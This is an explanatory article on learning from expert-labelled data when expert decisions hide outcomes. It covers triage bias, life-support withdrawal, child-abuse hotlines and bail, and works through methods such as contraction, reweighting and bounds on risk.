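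If a share r of a group needs priority and experts wrongly screen out a share b of those patients, the group passes the first step when r(1 − b) is below 0.05. For a rare but dangerous condition, a moderate bias is enough to bring r(1 − b) below that threshold.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also report a "true negative rate" for women, without a formula. The term normally means the share screened out among people who don't need priority, but their measure behaves like the share of screened-out women who didn't need priority. If 30 of 100 women need priority and a model screens out all 100, the usual rate is 100 per cent, because all 70 women who didn't need priority were screened out. The other measure is 70 per cent, which reflects the 30 women the model wrongly screened out.

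Training on outcomes alone avoids the shared bias only if the hospital records outcomes for the people experts screen out. When De-Arteaga and colleagues hid those outcomes, the outcome model's AUC also fell in the last version, to 0.695, presumably because the model had to predict women's outcomes from men's.

### A shift in selection rates

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that a large change in the gap between groups' selection rates, once expert decisions enter the labels, is a warning sign of shared bias. For example, an outcome model might select 40 per cent of both women and men for priority, while the amalgamated model selects 10 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men. The reason for this shift of 50 percentage points against women should be investigated.

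In the simulations, the shift against women was 0.588 when every expert screened out every woman, and between 0.104 and 0.210 in the other versions. The gap is clear, but it comes from a few simulated hospitals. A developer who finds a shift of 0.3 cannot tell from these numbers which kind of hospital their own resembles.

A large shift can also be an improvement. If doctors had recognised the needs of the Black patients whom the health-cost algorithm scored too low, and had agreed to enrol them, adding the doctors' decisions would have moved many places to those patients. The shift would have been large because the doctors didn't share the outcome label's bias.

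The check can also miss a bias that exists. If the same prejudice affects both the decisions and the outcomes, replacing one with the other may hardly change the selection rates. The check also works only for groups that the database records and that someone thinks to compare, so it would miss a shared bias against patients who describe their symptoms vaguely.

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the check to Allegheny County by breaking the results down by race. This is sensible, since call workers might share racial stereotypes that a blended model would learn. But the outcome used for comparison is foster placement, which caseworkers and judges decide. If the racial breakdown were similar with and without the call workers' decisions, that would suggest those decisions add little further disparity, but it wouldn't show that either label treats families fairly. If the breakdown changed a lot,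 we still wouldn't know whether the call workers' decisions or the placements were closer to the real danger to children.

### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Sometimes experts act on a mistaken prediction and cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, an imagined 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

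Such cases make up a large part of the records that models learn from. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that almost all deaths from brain injury in its cohort came after doctors withdrew treatment. Doctors stopped life support for most or nearly all patients with a poor prognosis. They also limited treatment early for about a third of those whose prognosis was uncertain.

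Doctors get lopsided feedback on decisions to withdraw treatment. If they are too hopeful, they continue treatment and eventually see that the patient doesn't recover. If they are too pessimistic, they withdraw treatment and the patient dies as predicted. Experience can correct the first mistake but not the second, so a whole profession could remain too pessimistic about some kinds of patients.

Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from 100 similar patients, ten of whom would have woken if treatment had continued. The records will show 100 predictions of no recovery and 100 deaths. Label amalgamation makes no difference here, because the decision and the outcome give the same wrong label for the same ten patients. A review of only the cases where the two labels differ would miss all ten.

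Standard measures of accuracy can even improve as the harm grows. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a medical centre uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients to treat. Patients with slow-growing tumours have better predicted survival, so the centre treats them and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who are the ones treatment helps.

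Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. If everyone is treated, 80 patients with slow tumours and 50 with fast tumours survive for six months. Under the new policy, 80 patients with slow tumours still survive, but only 20 with fast tumours do. The AUC of a model that ranks slow tumours above fast ones rises from 0.66 to 0.80, because 30 more of the patients it ranked low have died. The same would happen if doctors followed their own belief instead of a model's prediction.

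### Ten ways to label the same deaths

Schoeffer and colleagues examined how much the labels matter for 2,676 patients one American hospital treated after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so nobody knows whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers trained models using ten ways of handling these cases. One ignored them, one assumed that every withdrawal was correct, and others used estimates from a panel of experts.

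The ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes, with average AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions for patients whose treatment was withdrawn differed greatly. Doctors often use a 1 per cent chance of recovery as a threshold for withdrawing treatment. The model built on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct placed 52 per cent of the withdrawn patients at or below that threshold, compared with 0.6 per cent for the model trained on the most optimistic panel member's estimate for each patient.

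Using the panel only where its members agreed didn't solve the problem. A model trained on agreement in both directions put 10.9 per cent of the withdrawn patients at or below the threshold, while one trained only on agreement that recovery was hopeless put 43.9 per cent there. The choice of which agreements to include therefore changed the prognosis for about a third of these patients. Both models rely on the experts being right when they agree.

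Adjusting the probabilities afterwards wouldn't reconcile the models, because they also ranked patients differently. For 323 patients, at least one model predicted a chance of 1 per cent or less and another predicted more than 10 per cent. Testing on patients with known outcomes can't show which model to believe, because most of those patients had doctors who were hopeful enough to continue treatment.

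### Asking a second set of experts

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) reported the panel's estimates in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They recruited 38 leading specialists, who met online in groups of three or more and discussed about four patients an hour. After hearing each patient's details, the specialists independently estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. In many cases, at least one specialist saw substantial potential for recovery.

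That is useful evidence that the original decisions weren't all clear-cut. But the specialists knew from the question that the treating doctors had withdrawn treatment, and they had learned from the same kind of one-sided experience. Researchers could improve the test by mixing in patients who stayed on treatment and whose outcomes are known, without telling the panel which patients these were. They could then measure how often patients recovered after the panel had called recovery hopeless. The test would still be less informative about patients whom doctors almost never keep on treatment.

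In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used these estimates, as a reference for expert opinion and not as the truth. They studied 1,068 patients with usable outcomes and 1,429 without, including some whose treatment had ended because of another fatal event, such as organ failure. For a typical patient without a usable outcome, a neural network trained only on the known outcomes differed from the panel's average estimate by 41 percentage points. Training it to follow the panel closely cut the difference to 5 points.

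The AUC on known outcomes barely changed (0.882 and 0.884), but the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Always predicting 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. The second network had become far too pessimistic about patients who did recover, partly because the researchers had also given observed poor outcomes 32 times the normal weight. A simpler model trained on the panel's average estimates had a Brier score of 0.173 and differed from the panel by 16 points, so a model can follow the experts without such a large increase in error. Neither model's agreement with the panel shows that the panel was right.

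Other decisions can be checked for bias by hiding or changing the feature that might cause it. A hospital could remove a patient's sex from the file and ask another nurse to assess it, or give nurses files that differ only in the patient's sex. If their answers changed, that would be strong evidence of a stereotype. Neither test would reveal a gap in knowledge that all the nurses share, because a nurse who doesn't know that nausea can signal a heart attack will miss the sign whether or not the file says the patient is a woman.

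### Following patients who stay on treatment

Follow-up gives better evidence because it doesn't rely on another opinion. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients from eight German hospitals for a year. All were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability.

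Some of the usual signs of a hopeless case were wrong in the first week. Among patients who later did well and had their reflexes tested, 5 of 29 had no pupil or corneal reflexes. If doctors had withdrawn treatment because of that sign, their deaths would have seemed to confirm it. This could happen in practice, because most withdrawals take place about three to ten days after the cardiac arrest.

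But the study also supports some of the doctors' pessimism. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two unfavourable signs, and none of them had a good outcome. Sixteen patients are too few to rule out a recovery rate of up to about 20 per cent, but in larger studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, no patient had a good outcome when two of the recommended signs were unfavourable. The two-sign rule identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly, so it doesn't justify equal confidence about the other patients.

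Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 patients because their treatment was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment, which makes it less likely that many would have recovered. The follow-up still wasn't completely free of self-fulfilling prophecies, because doctors knew the test results and could limit treatment after four weeks.

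When follow-up begins also matters. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings. But the group included only patients who were still in a coma or unresponsive when they left hospital. It excluded anyone who had woken earlier, so the result provides little evidence about early mistakes.

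### Changing some decisions at random

Where it is ethical, an institution can test a belief its experts share by changing some of their decisions at random. Suppose a hospital's nurses send 2,000 women with nausea and jaw pain to the waiting room each year. The hospital could choose 200 of them at random for an immediate heart test. If 12 of the 200 were having heart attacks, the rate among all 2,000 would probably be between 3.5 and 10 per cent, or roughly 70 to 200 women. The selection has to be random because nurses would otherwise pick the women who already worried them.

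This test only adds care, so it is much easier to defend than withholding care at random. A child-protection agency could likewise investigate a random sample of the reports its workers agree to dismiss, although it would need to justify intruding on those families. No hospital could ethically withdraw life support at random, so knowledge about those patients has to come mainly from places and families that choose to continue treatment.

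## What can be learned when the expert's decision hides the outcome?

Suppose a child-abuse hotline receives 100 calls. Its workers investigate 50 of them and find harm in 20. The other 50 calls might all be harmless or might all involve harm, so the overall rate of harm is somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent. If experts agree that 30 of the uninvestigated calls are harmless, and they are right, only the remaining 20 could involve harm, and the upper limit falls to 40 per cent.

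An agency needs such assumptions only if it can't investigate a random sample of dismissed calls and must rely on its old records. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges.

| Assumption about the 50 uninvestigated calls | Calls with harm among them | Overall rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 50 | 20–70% |
| Experts agree that 30 are safe, and are right | 0 to 20 | 20–40% |
| They are no more dangerous than the investigated calls | 0 to 20 | 20–40% |
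| They are between half as dangerous and equally dangerous | 10 to 20 | 30–40% |
| They are equally dangerous | 20 | 40% |

The records of investigated calls can't show which row is correct. Each call wrongly labelled "safe" would also raise the upper limit, which would be 43 per cent instead of 40 if three of the 30 "safe" calls involved harm. The last row gives an exact answer because it rests on the strongest assumption. Developers make a version of this assumption, often without saying so, when they train a model on investigated calls and then use it to score every call.

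### Why reweighting needs every kind of case

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. Suppose a hotline gets 100 calls about toddlers and 100 about teenagers. Workers investigate 80 of the toddler calls and find harm in 24, but investigate only 20 of the teenager calls and find harm in two. They find harm in 26 per cent of the calls they investigate, but toddler calls are overrepresented among those.

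Reweighting counts each investigated call 1 / P(D = 1 | x) times, where P(D = 1 | x) is the chance that workers investigate a call with recorded facts x. Each investigated toddler call counts 1.25 times and each investigated teenager call counts five times. This gives an estimate of 30 harmed toddlers and 10 harmed teenagers among 200 calls, a harm rate of 20 per cent.

Reweighting requires positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of revealing its outcome. If workers dismissed every call about a teenager, they would leave no such calls to reweight, and the formula would divide by zero. If they investigated only one of 100 such calls, that call would stand for all 100, and the estimated rate of harm among teenagers would be either 0 or 100 per cent. A model trained on these records would still produce scores for teenagers, but it would be extrapolating from calls about toddlers.

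In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that positivity often fails when experts make the selection, because they base the decision that hides the outcome on their prediction of that outcome. The better call workers are at recognising safe calls, the fewer such calls they investigate. The law can also make positivity fail. In New Hampshire, courts may have to hold defendants arrested for murder, so there may be no records of how such defendants behave when released.

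### What the call worker heard

Reweighting can also fail when positivity holds. Suppose the 100 calls in the first example have identical recorded facts, and workers investigated the 50 in which the caller sounded frightened. They found harm in 20. Five of the other 50 calls, in which the caller sounded calm, also involved harm, but nobody investigated them.

The true rate is 25 per cent. Reweighting counts every investigated call twice and gives 40 per cent, because it treats investigated and uninvestigated calls with the same recorded facts as equally dangerous. A million more calls would not correct the error. Reweighting would work if the database also recorded the caller's tone and some calls from calm callers were investigated. If none were, positivity would fail.

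### Filling in the missing labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues' 2018 method, which is simpler than label amalgamation and came before it, uses the experts' agreement to deal with the failure of positivity. If a decision model gives a call less than a 5 per cent chance of investigation, the method labels the call as safe. The remaining calls keep their observed outcomes. Every kind of call among them has at least a 5 per cent chance of investigation, so the developer can reweight them without any call counting more than 20 times.

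The method was tested on Allegheny County's hotline records from 2010 to 2014, using the first report about each child. It made almost no difference to the outcome model's overall accuracy. Workers seldom dismissed a kind of call consistently enough for the decision model to be confident about it, and the outcome model already gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers did dismiss consistently.

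They then altered the records so that every call with an estimated chance of investigation of 90 per cent or less was both dismissed and safe. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and filling in the labels fixed this. Tests on investigated calls didn't reveal the difference between the two models, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed a serious fault.

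Because the records were altered to make the experts right, the test provides no evidence that real workers are right about the calls they dismiss. Here too, a developer should first set aside decisions made under a rule. If the law requires a judge to detain everyone accused of murder, detaining them involves no prediction about whether they would return to court.

De-Arteaga and colleagues say that filling in labels neither solves nor worsens the problem of unrecorded information, because the method never fills in labels for calls where such information makes workers' decisions differ. This is only roughly true with a cut-off of 5 per cent. Workers might investigate 4 per cent of some kind of call because those callers sounded frightened, and the method would still treat that kind of call as one that experts dismiss.

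In medicine, developers sometimes label every untested patient as healthy without checking for agreement. Suppose 10 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have an infection, and doctors test 80 per cent of the infected men but 50 per cent of the infected women. If the tests are accurate, the labels will show an infection rate of 8 per cent in men and 5 per cent in women. A model trained on these labels would wrongly predict a lower risk for women.

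### Using the most lenient judge

Filling in labels needs experts to agree, but another approach relies on their differences, because one expert may have revealed an outcome that another would have hidden. These differences can be large. Leslie and co-authors' 2025 guide to such research describes a 1932 study of New Jersey courts that assigned convicted defendants to judges at random. Imprisonment rates ranged from 33.6 per cent for the most lenient judge to 57.7 per cent for the most severe.

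Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. In a bail case, the judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only released defendants can miss their court date. If a model would release someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what would have happened. But if it would jail someone whom the judge released, the court's records show whether that person came back. The method, called contraction, therefore starts with a lenient judge's releases and only ever removes people from them:

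1. Take the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. Suppose she releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them miss court.
2. Choose a stricter release rate to test, such as 70 per cent.
3. Rank the 90 released defendants by the model's predicted risk, and treat the 20 riskiest as jailed.
4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 70. If 10 of the 20 riskiest missed court, the other 70 account for eight.

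A second, stricter judge actually releases 70 out of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 70 miss court. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges' defendants are alike on average, including in ways that no database records. When the model cuts down the lenient judge's releases, there are eight missed court dates per 100 defendants, compared with 12 for the stricter judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released.

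The result describes the lenient judge and the model working together, not the model alone. She had already jailed 10 people, perhaps after noticing something in court that the model couldn't use. Suppose the model, choosing alone, would jail 30 people but release six of those 10. It would then release 64 of the defendants she released. If seven of those 64 missed court, the model's total would be between seven and 13, because we don't know how many of the other six would have missed court. The stricter judge's 12 falls inside that range, so we can't conclude from the records that the model alone would do better. Contraction is more informative about the model alone when the model would also jail the people the lenient judge jailed.

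It also can't test a release rate above 90 per cent, because that would mean releasing people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. And if the most lenient judge heard only a few dozen cases, her low rate of missed court dates may be due to luck.

### Bail decisions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied contraction to bail decisions in New York City. They grouped judges by leniency, so that the comparison didn't depend on one unusual judge, and found that a model could choose whom to jail better than the stricter groups did. The extra defendants whom strict judges jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, not just from the high end.

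The study is better known for a larger claim, that a model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In the New York data, "crime" mainly means missing court. The gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime, and could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

Those figures come from a simulation in which the model ranks all the defendants afresh and therefore releases some whom judges jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would act like released defendants with similar recorded facts. That assumption fails when judges act on information missing from the records. They checked how the results changed if jailed defendants were riskier than released ones who looked the same on paper. This makes the claim more credible,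 but the claim still rests on assumptions that contraction avoids. Contraction gives stronger evidence, but only for the narrower conclusion that judges who want to jail more people could choose them better.

### From several decision-makers to one rate

Contraction compares a model with judges but doesn't estimate how risky defendants are overall. For that, researchers can treat the assignment of cases as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether we see an outcome but is otherwise unrelated to it. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, list three conditions:

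- Decision-makers differ in how often they reveal the outcome for cases with the same recorded facts.
- Which decision-maker gets a case is unrelated to the true outcome and to anything unrecorded that affects it, once the recorded facts are taken into account.
- The decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only by revealing or hiding it.

Random assignment creates the second condition, but it can fail in practice. A hotline might send its hardest calls to its most experienced worker. Lenient judges might also set stricter release conditions, such as a curfew, which would change how their defendants behave.

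The worker in the earlier example investigates 50 of 100 calls and finds harm in 20, so the overall rate of harm is between 20 per cent (if none of the other 50 calls involve harm) and 70 per cent (if all do). Suppose a colleague investigates 80 of 100 comparable calls and finds harm in 26. By the same reasoning, the rate is between 26 and 46 per cent. Since the rate is the same for both workers, it must lie where the two ranges overlap, which is 26 to 46 per cent. Chen and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can narrow the range any more.

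An exact answer needs another condition. If it holds, the rate of harm among cases with recorded facts x is

P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(DY, Z | x) / Cov(D, Z | x)

Here Z is the decision-maker, Y is the true outcome, D = 1 if the decision reveals Y, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. With two workers, the formula divides the extra harm the second worker finds by the extra calls that worker investigates. In the example, this is (26 − 20) / (80 − 50), or 20 per cent.

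But 20 per cent can't be the rate of harm among all calls, because the second worker found harm in 26 calls out of 100. If the second worker investigates every call the first one would, plus 30 more, then 20 per cent is the rate among those 30. The formula treats those 30 as typical of all calls, which they aren't if workers investigate the most worrying calls first.

The extra condition rules this out. It requires that, for cases with the same recorded facts, any unrecorded information that changes how much the choice of worker matters must be unrelated to the outcome. Chen and colleagues give three situations in which it holds:

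- The recorded facts already include everything useful for predicting the outcome.
- The unrecorded information that affects decisions is independent of the unrecorded information that affects outcomes.
- Every decision-maker responds to the unrecorded information by adding the same amount to the probability of a yes.

The last one is the least obvious. Suppose half of 200 callers sound frightened, and harm is present in 40 per cent of their calls and 10 per cent of the others, or 25 per cent overall. One worker investigates 50 per cent of frightened callers and 20 per cent of calm ones, while a colleague investigates 80 per cent and 50 per cent. A frightened tone therefore raises both workers' rates of investigation by 30 percentage points. The first worker would investigate 70 of the 200 calls and find harm in 22. The second would investigate 130 and find harm in 37. The formula divides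 the 15 additional cases of harm by the 60 additional investigations, which gives the correct overall rate of 25 per cent.

This pattern can easily fail. If the first worker already investigated 90 per cent of frightened callers, no colleague could investigate them at a rate 30 points higher, so most of the extra investigations would have to involve calm callers. Chen and colleagues consider the condition very strong and often implausible.

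*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) compares judges with different release rates to estimate the average risk of misconduct before trial for each race. Suppose judges who release 60, 70 and 80 per cent of defendants see misconduct in 15, 16 and 17 per cent of those they release. If the trend continued, a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in 19 per cent, the average risk of all defendants. These estimates let the researchers separate differences in risk from differences in treatment. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges treating people of equal risk differently.

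The answer depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient real judge, so it is more convincing if some judges release nearly everyone. It also helps if judges differ mainly in leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses what can happen when they also observe and interpret evidence differently. Researchers who study judges often assume average monotonicity, which means roughly that judges who are more lenient overall are at least as likely to release any particular defendant. This assumption can fail when judges read the same evidence differently. And if the more lenient judges are also worse at spotting risky defendants, a rising rate of misconduct will partly reflect their poor judgement, and the line will overestimate the average risk.

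### Training a model on ranges

A developer who doesn't believe the exact formula can still train a model on the ranges. Chen and colleagues do this by choosing the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. If the chance of harm is between 26 and 46 per cent, "no harm" is the more likely answer throughout the range. If it is between 40 and 80 per cent, either answer could be more likely, but wrongly predicting "no harm" could lead to a larger loss, so the method predicts harm. It also gives such a case less weight in training the closer the middle of the range is to 50 per cent.

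The test used 10,459 home-loan applications with complete repayment records. The applications were randomly assigned to 10 simulated loan officers, whose decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. Outcomes were hidden for the applications the officers turned down. Ordinary reweighting did about as well as making no correction. The method based on ranges did better, and its advantage grew with the hidden variable's influence.

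It also beat the exact formula in simulations where the formula's extra condition held. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the formula divides by an estimated quantity. If two loan officers approve 50 and 52 per cent of applications, the formula divides by the difference of two percentage points, and a chance error of one point in either rate could change that difference to one or three. An exact answer can therefore be a worse guide than a range even when its assumptions are true. However, the simulations used ideal random assignment, so they don't show how well the methods would work for a court or hotline where assignment is only roughly random.

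### Choosing how much to assume

Outcomes from several decision-makers aren't the only way to narrow a range. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe many kinds of assumption with one equation:

P(Y = 1 | x) = μ(x) + π(x) × δ(x)

For cases with recorded facts x, μ is the rate among those whose outcome we see, π is the share whose outcome is hidden, and δ is how much higher the rate is among the hidden cases. In the first example, μ is 0.4 and π is 0.5. If we assume nothing, δ can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, so the overall rate can be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. If we assume δ is 0, the overall rate is exactly 40 per cent.

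A researcher can make an assumption between these extremes, for instance that the hidden rate is at least half the visible rate and at most equal to it. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same kind of check for jailed defendants, but here the limits can depend on each case's recorded facts.

A second outcome that is available for everyone, such as hospital visits for injuries, can also narrow the range. Suppose the hospital record matches the investigation's finding on harm in 80 per cent of investigated calls, and 10 per cent of the children in uninvestigated calls have such a visit. If the two would match just as often for uninvestigated calls, the rate of harm among those calls must be between 10 and 30 per cent. The overall rate is then between 25 and 35 per cent, rather than between 20 and 70. But the match could be much worse among dismissed calls if call workers mainly dismiss the kinds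 of neglect that leave no injury.

All of these limits depend on the researcher's choices, so it is useful to start from a conclusion and work out what would make it false. Suppose an agency wants to know whether fewer than half of its 100 calls involve harm, and 20 of the 50 it investigated did. For the total to reach half, 30 of the 50 dismissed calls would have to involve harm, a rate of 60 per cent, or 1.5 times the rate among investigated calls. Someone who is confident that dismissed calls are less dangerous than investigated ones can conclude that fewer than half involve harm without knowing the exact rate.

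Rambachan and colleagues used this approach on personal-loan applications to a large Australian bank. The bank saw a default only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. Among funded loans, an existing credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how different unfunded applicants would have to be from funded ones for this gap to disappear across all applications. They also found that who counted as a high or low risk depended substantially on the assumptions, so the choice of assumptions could affect who got credit.

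Their formal results still require positivity. If workers never investigate calls about teenagers, there is no observed rate to multiply by 0.5 or 1.5. The rate for those calls could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, unless other information narrows the range.

### Decisions that a range can settle

Wide ranges can still expose mistakes. Suppose a judge releases some defendants from one group, and 45 per cent of them miss court. The judge also jails defendants from a second group, and other judges' records suggest that at most 30 per cent of them would miss court if released, whatever the judge noticed about them. If a missed court date and a stay in jail matter equally in both groups, the judge could reduce missed court dates by jailing more of the first group and fewer of the second.

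The economist Ashesh Rambachan applied a test of this kind to 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that at least 32 per cent of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Their decisions can't be explained by an accurate view of the risks and a consistent weighing of the harms. A model would not necessarily do better, and the test depends on an assumption about which features of a defendant may affect the judge's priorities. If a judge has a good reason to care more about missed court dates in the second group, the decisions in the example may not be mistakes.

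The difference in accuracy between two models can also be known more precisely than the accuracy of either one. Suppose both predict "no harm" for all 50 uninvestigated calls, and among the 50 investigated calls one model makes 15 errors and the other makes 10. The first model's total is between 15 and 65 errors, and the second's is between 10 and 60. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the second model always makes five fewer errors because any harm among the uninvestigated calls adds the same number of errors to both totals.

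*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm is better for either of two groups, or fairer between them, without being worse on another of these criteria. Regulators may care about the frontier because US employment law can require an employer to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well.

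When outcomes are missing, each possible way of filling them in gives a different frontier between accuracy and fairness. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how equally the algorithm selects from the two groups. This fairness measure doesn't require outcomes. They check whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An agency could therefore learn that it should replace its algorithm without learning how accurate either algorithm is.

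If some way of filling in the hidden outcomes puts the current algorithm on the frontier, the records can't rule out that it is there. Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier exactly only if hidden and visible outcomes follow the same pattern for people with the same recorded facts, and every kind of person has a real chance of having a visible outcome. These two conditions also make reweighting work. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied the method to real data.

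### When nobody looks, and when someone does

Comparing call workers' decisions is useful when they disagree about a kind of report, but it gives no information when they all dismiss it. Of these methods, only filling in the labels from their agreement then produces a prediction, and the records can't show whether it is right. A developer could instead use deferral and leave such reports to a person.

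If even one worker investigates the calls that colleagues agree are safe, the differences between workers can test that consensus, even when the staff is so large that the decision model still predicts dismissal. In the first example, the experts agreed that 30 of every 100 calls were safe, which put the overall rate of harm at 40 per cent or less. Suppose a colleague with comparable calls investigates 90 of every 100 and finds harm in 46. If there are enough calls to rule out chance, at least six of the 30 "safe" calls in each 100 must have involved harm. It would make sense for any agency to look for such a colleague before filling in labels.

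An agency that can still influence new decisions can also investigate or approve some cases partly to learn from them. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* studies how to balance the initial losses from doing this against the later benefits. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between individuals, a lender approves applicants as long as the estimated chance of repayment is above a threshold. The best threshold starts low, because early loans also provide information, and rises as the lender collects more outcomes. A lender who was strict from the start might wrongly turn away a whole group after a few early defaults and never see the repayments that would have corrected the mistake.

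## When does a human in the loop improve the model's decision?

A doctor who overrules a model can improve its decision only by knowing something that the model doesn't. Even then, the knowledge makes no difference if it wouldn't change the patient's treatment, and the doctor can do harm by overruling the model in the wrong cases.

### Patients the model can't tell apart

Comparing error rates isn't enough to find out whether doctors have information that a model lacks. Suppose doctors admit far too many patients to hospital but can see from a patient's pallor who is bleeding heavily. A model may make fewer errors than these doctors and still lack that information.

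Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for this kind of knowledge using pairs of patients whose recorded facts are identical. Suppose a doctor admits one patient of a pair and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to have needed hospital care. If the doctor had nothing to go on except the recorded facts, the admitted patient would be the wrong one as often as the right one. The test has four steps:

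1. Pair cases whose recorded facts are the same, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the experts' real decisions.
3. Swap the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one-half, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000. If the shuffled decisions hardly ever have as few errors as the real ones, the experts' decisions contain information about the outcome that the recorded facts don't.

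They applied this to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. An outcome counted as bad if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

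| Who decides | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad-outcome patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors appear to know something about their patients that the score leaves out, even though they look worse than a simple rule that anyone could apply by hand. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. In the other 956, it would have made no difference because the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. No model trained on only those nine facts could have told the patients in a pair apart. If the doctors had no extra knowledge either, the chance of such an uneven split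 would be less than one in a billion.

This is very strong evidence that the doctors knew something, but they may not have known much. They made about 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points, than if the same decisions had been assigned at random within each pair. Some of what they knew could be added to a better model. For example, the score ignores blood-thinning drugs, which make bleeding more dangerous, but a doctor can ask whether a patient takes them.

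Another explanation is that admission affects the outcome. A specialist might treat a hospital patient whose bleeding would have stopped at home. The records would show a bad outcome for that patient and a recovery for a similar patient who was sent home, and the pair would count in the doctors' favour even if they had decided whom to admit by coin toss. In these hospitals, the specialist who decides on treatment is not the doctor who decides on admission, which reduces the problem, but Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

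A child-abuse hotline couldn't run the test on its screening decisions with foster placement as the outcome. Placement is observed only for calls that are screened in (the selective labels problem), so the screened-out call in a pair has no outcome. The hotline could use hospital visits for injuries instead, since those records cover both children.

### Sets of cases that no model can separate

Exact pairs are rare when the records are rich, and no two chest X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that a chosen class of models can't tell apart. A set of cases S is indistinguishable for a class of models F if, for every model f in F,

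|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. In other words, inside the set, no model's predictions rise or fall noticeably with the outcome. The choice of class matters, because a neural network might easily separate cases that look alike to every logistic regression.

The method divides all cases into such sets and, within each, fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement D. Alur and colleagues prove that the average squared error then satisfies

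error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, D | X in S)² ≤ error of any model in F + 2α

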